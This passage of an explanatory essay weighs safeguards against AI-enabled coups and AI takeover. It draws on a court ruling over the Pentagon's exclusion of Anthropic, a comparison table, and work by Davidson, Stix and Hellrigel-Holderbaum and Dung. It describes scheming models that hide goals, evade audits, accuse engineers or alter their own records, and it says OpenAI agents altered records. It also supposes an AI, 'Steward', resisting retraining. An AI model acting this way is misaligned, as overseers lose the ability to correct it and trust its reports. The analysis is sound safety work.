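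The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the appeals court's reasoning. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and held that the second law did not require Anthropic to have meant any harm.

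The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that, after the ruling, the government could use this law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. Companies that hope to sell to the military therefore have a reason to offer AI that obeys orders. Davidson and colleagues thought this was one way singular loyalty might arise without anyone planning a coup. Removing an AI's ability to refuse lawful orders it finds objectionable might also remove its ability to refuse unlawful ones.

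The Pentagon's position is defensible, though. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court also relied on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory change it through updates. Anyone who worries that an executive might give military AI a secret loyalty should want the government to ask who can alter the models it uses. The exclusion was also far from complete, since public-sector security teams got access to Mythos 5.2 two months after the ruling.

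In this case, fear of unreliable AI also restrained a government, as Filan hoped it would restrain people plotting a power grab. But the Pentagon was reacting to a company that announced its limits and a model that openly refused some requests. A scheming model would have answered the researchers' questions and given the Pentagon no such reason to keep it out.

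## Which protections help in both cases, and which conflict

The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about whether a country is safer with an AI that can refuse orders. Such an AI could stop a president from staging a coup, but if its values are wrong, it could also obstruct a legitimate government. Other protections can also reduce one of these risks while increasing the other, and people have to choose among them before they know how hard alignment will be.

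Davidson told Filan that most of the protections he favours reduce both risks. He thinks the main conflict is over whether to bring all advanced AI development into a single project. The table compares nine protections but leaves out AI takeover when alignment is solved, because the AI then does what its operators want. The entries are judgements based on argument, since nobody has measured how much any of these protections would lower either risk.

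| Measure | Power grabs if alignment is solved | Power grabs if alignment is hard | AI takeover if alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden goals | Can expose a secret loyalty | Same, but a false pass may encourage a plotter | Can expose scheming, less reliably |
| Security against insiders | Makes a loyalty harder to install | Same | Hinders AI from altering its successors |
| Openness about capabilities and use | Shows that a group is pulling ahead | Same, and may scare off plotters | Shows reliance on doubtful systems |
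| Records of who instructs the AI | Can expose a plot | Same, if the AI can't edit them | Can expose unauthorised work |
| Slower development | Gives institutions time | Same | Gives alignment research time |
| Access for few people | Fewer misusers, more concentration | Same | Fewer ways out, fewer people to spot faults |
| A single project | Helps whoever runs it | Same | Less racing, but one failure affects everything |
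| Wide distribution | Prevents a monopoly | Weaker check if all use the same flawed AI | Harder to contain |
| AI that refuses illegitimate orders | Limits rulers | Limits them only if it really refuses | Harder to correct |

### Catching plotters and misaligned AI

Audits can help in both cases because a secretly loyal AI and a scheming AI both hide their goals. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training data, the code that trained it and the history of changes to that code. If a company won't give outsiders that much access, its own staff could do the deeper audit and outsiders a shallower one.

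Davidson told Filan that very few people work on detecting loyalties that somebody is trying to hide. He would like experiments that vary what attackers and defenders can do. An attacker might only be able to post text online for a model to learn from, or might be able to add training examples or edit the training code. The defenders might or might not see the changes. Once researchers know the conditions under which defenders reliably win, companies can set up their training to meet them.

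If alignment is hard, it matters who sees the results of an AI audit. If the AI fails and the result is public, it warns everyone and may also deter a plotter who had trusted the AI. If only the chief executive sees the result, he learns whether he can trust the AI in a plot. A false pass reassures everyone, which is dangerous because auditors miss many planted goals even in today's models.

Security against insiders would make loyalties harder to plant. AI companies have mostly tried to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But Davidson thinks preventing coups depends more on stopping people from changing the weights without permission. Davidson and colleagues recommend that different teams handle different stages of development, that several people review all the code, and that the controls apply even to the most senior executives.

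They also recommend fingerprinting each finished model. Engineers compute a short code, called a hash, from the model's weights and store it in several safe places. Altering the model changes its hash, so engineers can detect tampering by checking the hash regularly. Filan suggested that computer chips might one day do the checking, so that outsiders would know a company was running the same model it had submitted for testing.

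A matching fingerprint shows only that the model hasn't changed, so a model that was scheming from the start would also match. But the other controls also work against misaligned AI. An AI working as an engineer might try to pass its own goals to its successor, and a second team reviewing its code could catch it. This protection weakens if copies of the same AI write the code, review it and guard the weights. Davidson and his co-authors want separate human teams to stay in charge of the different stages even after AI can do all the work.

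Companies use their most capable AI systems internally before anyone else can, and may never release some of them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn that a scheming AI could gather resources while doing the company's research, or that the company could build up enormous power without outsiders noticing. To prevent both, they propose that companies set rules for who may use an internal system and why, with a board to oversee them. Companies would also describe the system's abilities and safety tests to selected staff and government agencies before putting it to work.

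Some of this may not need new laws. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that most used the word "deploy" in a way that could include a company's own use of its AI. Davidson and colleagues would also share the information with legislators from every major party, so that the officials who receive it cannot keep it to themselves.

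Records of who tells the AI to do what help because many steps towards a coup look innocent on their own. Lobbying is legal, and programmers look for security flaws in order to fix them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to record requests over many sessions and compare them with each person's duties. For example, a request to train a model without safeguards might be routine for a safety tester, but the same request might be alarming if it came from the head of finance.

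People looking for misaligned AI need much the same records as people looking for power grabs, but may search them for different things. They worry about "rogue deployments", in which AI runs without anyone's permission. Davidson told Filan that coups make him worry more about permitted uses. An alarm that responded only to unauthorised activity would miss a chief executive who used his own authorised access to plot a coup, but monitoring every large use of computing power could catch both him and a rogue AI.

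Davidson and his co-authors also want AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. An aligned AI could do this very well, but a scheming AI might not report the plotter it was helping, and might accuse an engineer who was about to expose the AI. Investigators would need records that the AI could not alter, and OpenAI's agents altered some of their own records in July.

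### Slowing down for a different reason

Slower development gives researchers more time to work on alignment, and legislatures and armies more time to write rules before they depend on AI. It also makes a lead less useful to someone planning a power grab, because being four months ahead gives a company a smaller advantage in capability when progress is slow.

Governments may be unwilling to slow AI down to prevent an AI takeover if they see little evidence of misalignment. Davidson and colleagues think the danger of coups might persuade them instead. Someone who believes AI does what people tell it to has an answer to the argument about AI takeover, but the argument about coups usually assumes the same thing. There is also plenty of historical evidence that people seize power when they can, so he still has reason not to want a rival to have an army of obedient machines.

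This would be especially useful if alignment were failing without anyone noticing. The systems would be hiding their misalignment, so evidence of it would be weak, but a slowdown that governments adopted out of fear of one another would still give researchers time to discover the problem. Davidson made the suggestion in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face gave people a clear example of AI misbehaving. But governments may stop worrying about misalignment again if later models do well in tests.

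A slowdown meant only to prevent coups could also leave some dangerous projects running. For example, a government that feared a coup by company executives might stop the companies' AI development and continue its own in secret. The government would then have exclusive access to the best AI, and if alignment is hard, it could still build a system that nobody can control.

### How many people should have the best AI

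Anyone who can use a dangerous capability might misuse it, but limiting it to a few people gives those few more power over everyone else. Davidson and colleagues think the right number depends on the capability. They would keep weapons research to a small group and have several parts of government oversee it. Hacking tools would go first to the people who protect important systems. Outside auditors and employees on many teams would all have the AI that does AI research, so that no small group could create loyalties the others couldn't detect. The public would get AI that is good at political strategy. If that proved too dangerous, all political parties and even some foreign governments should still get it.

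They warn that withholding a capability from everyone is safe only if nobody can get around the safeguards, because if one person can, that person alone will have it.

When alignment is hard, narrow access gives a misaligned AI fewer networks to reach and fewer people to manipulate, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice something wrong. Wide access is meant to help a president's opponents resist him by giving them the same AI he has. But if the president, the courts and the legislature all take advice from copies of one scheming model, they can no longer act as independent checks on one another.

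Using several different models would help. Davidson suggested to Filan that one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's AI could shut the robot down. If alignment is solved, this is a strong protection, since a secret loyalty in one system is little reason to suspect one in the other. If alignment is hard, two companies that train their models similarly may end up with similar faults, and two misaligned systems might both gain by cooperating. Separate suppliers also add little safety if they all use the same company's AI to design their products.

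Publishing a model's weights distributes it most widely, because anyone with enough computing power can then run or retrain it, and the developer can't take it back. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, say that more people could then misuse the model, and that it would be harder to make sure everyone ran it in an aligned form. But they also say that independent researchers could study it more easily and that power would be less concentrated.

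The protections conflict most over whether to have a single national AI project. Davidson and colleagues explain how such a project would help someone plotting to seize power. Nobody outside would understand its systems well enough to audit them, and no comparable AI would exist to monitor them. The project would have no competitors pushing it to sell its best models. The government and army would also rely on it for all their AI, so one secret loyalty could spread to all the systems they use. But a single project could spend more on safety and better protect its models from theft, including theft by the AI itself.

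If alignment is solved, most of the safety benefits of a single project no longer matter, but the danger of a coup remains. If alignment is hard, a single project could stop at the first warning sign without a domestic rival overtaking it. But somebody has to decide to stop, and that person could be someone like Dr Reeves, who runs a single project in the coups report's story and surrounds the White House with robots.

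Davidson told Filan that a carefully designed central project might make a coup less likely than it is now, because so little restrains companies. He thinks several regulated projects would probably be better still. If a government centralises development anyway, he and his co-authors want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it. They would also prevent any one official from making the important decisions alone, and let several organisations sell the project's models.

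### AI that refuses illegitimate orders

AI companies write documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, and train the models to follow them. Davidson and colleagues want all such documents to forbid helping with coups. In April 2025 they thought the existing rules were not designed for this, because AI was still too weak to help much with coups.

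Under the rules they propose, AI would obey the law and refuse to install secret loyalties or get around a company's security. Government AI would not work for a politician's private benefit, and company AI would not help executives escape their board's oversight. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens.

Davidson describes a broader version of this idea in an interview on the Future of Life Institute podcast. As people hand work over to AI, they could choose systems that follow the law and company rules instead of a president's or chief executive's commands, and that report suspicious activity to several powerful people. By the time AI progress became very fast, these systems would already be helping to keep power balanced.

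However, obeying the law is sometimes a bad idea, and it is sometimes unclear what the law requires. Filan pointed out that the United States exists because the American colonies broke British law, and that the US Constitution provides for an army and a navy but doesn't mention an air force. Davidson agreed that law-following AI might make countries too rigid. He also noted that an automated army would have to do something if, for example, California tried to secede illegally with wide public support. Whoever builds the army partly determines in advance what it would do, even if they don't intend to.

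Davidson and colleagues consider three ways for AI to interpret unclear rules, and find dangers in all of them. It could follow the writers' intentions, but they might have some that nobody else could find in the text. It could defer to a court or committee, which could then use its authority to stage a coup. Or it could interpret the text for itself, but might accept a loophole that no sensible person would. Davidson suggested to Filan that AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were trying to be reasonable. The report's firmest advice is to test the rules beforehand on a huge number of cases, including absurd ones.

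These proposals assume that AI will follow whichever rules its developers choose. If alignment is hard, an AI might refuse to help with a coup in every test and then help with a real one because it had something to gain. It might also refuse legitimate orders. Suppose that President Marlow falls from power and his elected successor tells engineers to retrain Steward, the AI that ran Marlow's government. If Steward has learned to resist illegitimate orders, it might call the retraining illegitimate, either sincerely or as an excuse to protect its own goals.

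Many safety researchers therefore want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. But as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, people can redirect a corrigible AI towards terrible ends. Corrigibility would help the new president deal with Steward, but it would have helped Marlow just as much when he wanted to use Steward in the coup.

One partial solution is an AI that refuses to do certain things, such as arresting judges, but never resists correction, including retraining. Marlow could then have engineers retrain it until it was willing to arrest judges, so the protection would depend on who can authorise retraining. If several independent people had to approve retraining, a ruler could not easily remove the refusals, and an honest government could still fix a faulty system.

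For military machines, Davidson and colleagues propose an off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on anything the AI has learned. If alignment is hard, this would be more reliable than counting on the AI to refuse. But a president with the only switch could use it to disable the machines defending the legislature, so control of the switch would need to be shared too. Even an AI that always refuses might not stop a plotter who has some loyal systems, because the plotter may only need the others to do nothing.

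### When better alignment makes misuse easier

Corrigibility is one example of a wider trade-off between preventing AI takeovers and preventing human power grabs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that developers of AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work would risk an AI takeover if alignment failed and a human power grab if it succeeded.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this conflict follows from the meaning of alignment. An AI aligned with one group may harm people outside it, but nobody would be outside if the AI took account of everyone whose interests matter morally. They also distinguish an AI whose goals match its operators' goals today from one whose goals change with theirs. The first kind is harder to misuse over a long period because its goals will stay fixed while a ruler's plans change, but this also means it can easily become misaligned.

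In practice, though, they think several common methods make misuse easier:

- **Training on feedback** uses ratings from people or another AI to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. A more helpful model is also more helpful to criminals. Training it to be harmless partly offsets this, but users keep finding ways around that training, and a small amount of further training can remove it.
- **Representation engineering** changes a model's internal activity to make it more honest, for example, but can just as well make it less honest. It requires access to the model's internals, so its likeliest misusers are developers, or anyone who obtains the weights.
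- **Corrigibility** makes it easier to give an AI new goals, whoever is giving them.

They are less worried about robustness work, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when conditions change or users try to trick it, because that work isn't meant to give the model new goals. They looked at only a few methods and call the matter necessarily speculative.

Some critics of safety research go further and call alignment a trap. They argue that aligned AI would free a ruler from relying on people who might be disloyal. Even Stalin was never sure of his subordinates, and the East German secret police relied on informants who might lie or change sides. Aligned AI would also sell better, so safety research could bring dangerous AI sooner. On this view, it might be better to slow AI down than to make it more controllable, and it might also help to keep safety methods secret.

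AI that nobody can control may concentrate power in itself. Treating all safety research alike is also misleading, because experiments that reveal how AI could betray its owner are more likely to discourage a plotter than to help him. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung avoid this by comparing methods. They would not give up on alignment, but they want more work on robustness, on ways to limit the damage an untrusted AI could do, and above all on good governance, because measures such as independent risk assessments and less racing could reduce one danger without increasing the other.

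Both arguments change if alignment fails. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think catastrophic misuse of completely unaligned AI would be extremely hard, and perhaps often impossible. If alignment fails openly at every level, little trade-off remains, because alignment research that doesn't work gives a would-be ruler nothing to use.

The trade-off is worst when alignment only partly works. An AI might then be obedient enough to carry out a coup but not obedient enough to leave the plotter in charge afterwards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise a similar possibility, that partial alignment could make misuse much more likely while barely reducing the risk of takeover. They also mention that unreliable techniques might lead to misuse by creating a false sense of safety, but they set that case aside.

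When alignment is hard, the most harmful methods are probably those that remove the signs of misalignment but leave its cause. They make AI look controllable when it isn't, which encourages people planning a power grab and hides the danger from everyone else. Methods that reveal misalignment help against both power grabs and misaligned AI, even if nobody yet knows how to fix the problems they find.

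### Moving the danger from one group to another

In an interview recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that she worries some measures may only change who can seize power. Audits of AI systems for secret loyalties make it harder for a company to stage a coup. But a well-meaning company might want a hidden way to disable its AI if the government used it to seize power, and the audits would take that away. Government oversight of AI companies restrains executives but gives officials more opportunity to abuse their own position. A tool that helps citizens organise might also help people plotting to seize power.

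When Filan asked whether employees might secretly add a rule against coups to their company's AI, Davidson replied that this was too similar to installing a secret loyalty and should be taboo. Hidden safeguards have another drawback if alignment is hard, because engineers who find that a model is hiding something would not know whether it was a colleague's safeguard or the AI's own goal.

Merely moving control from a company to a government, or back, is also less useful if alignment is hard. If nobody can really control the AI, the move changes who might attempt a coup with it but does little to stop the AI from taking power.

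Davidson and colleagues favour arrangements that neither the company nor the government can cancel alone, such as contracts that give each a veto over dangerous projects. Powerful people might agree to these now, while none of them knows who will have the chance to seize power. A determined ruler could still dismantle some protections. But Davidson and colleagues think many potential plotters are opportunists, so most attempts might never happen if nobody had an easy chance.

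Hadshar prefers measures that strengthen many checks at once. She wants several branches of government to have the best AI, and people to have better AI tools for understanding what is going on around them. If alignment is hard, judges and journalists who rely on such tools will also need ways to check them without depending on the same models.
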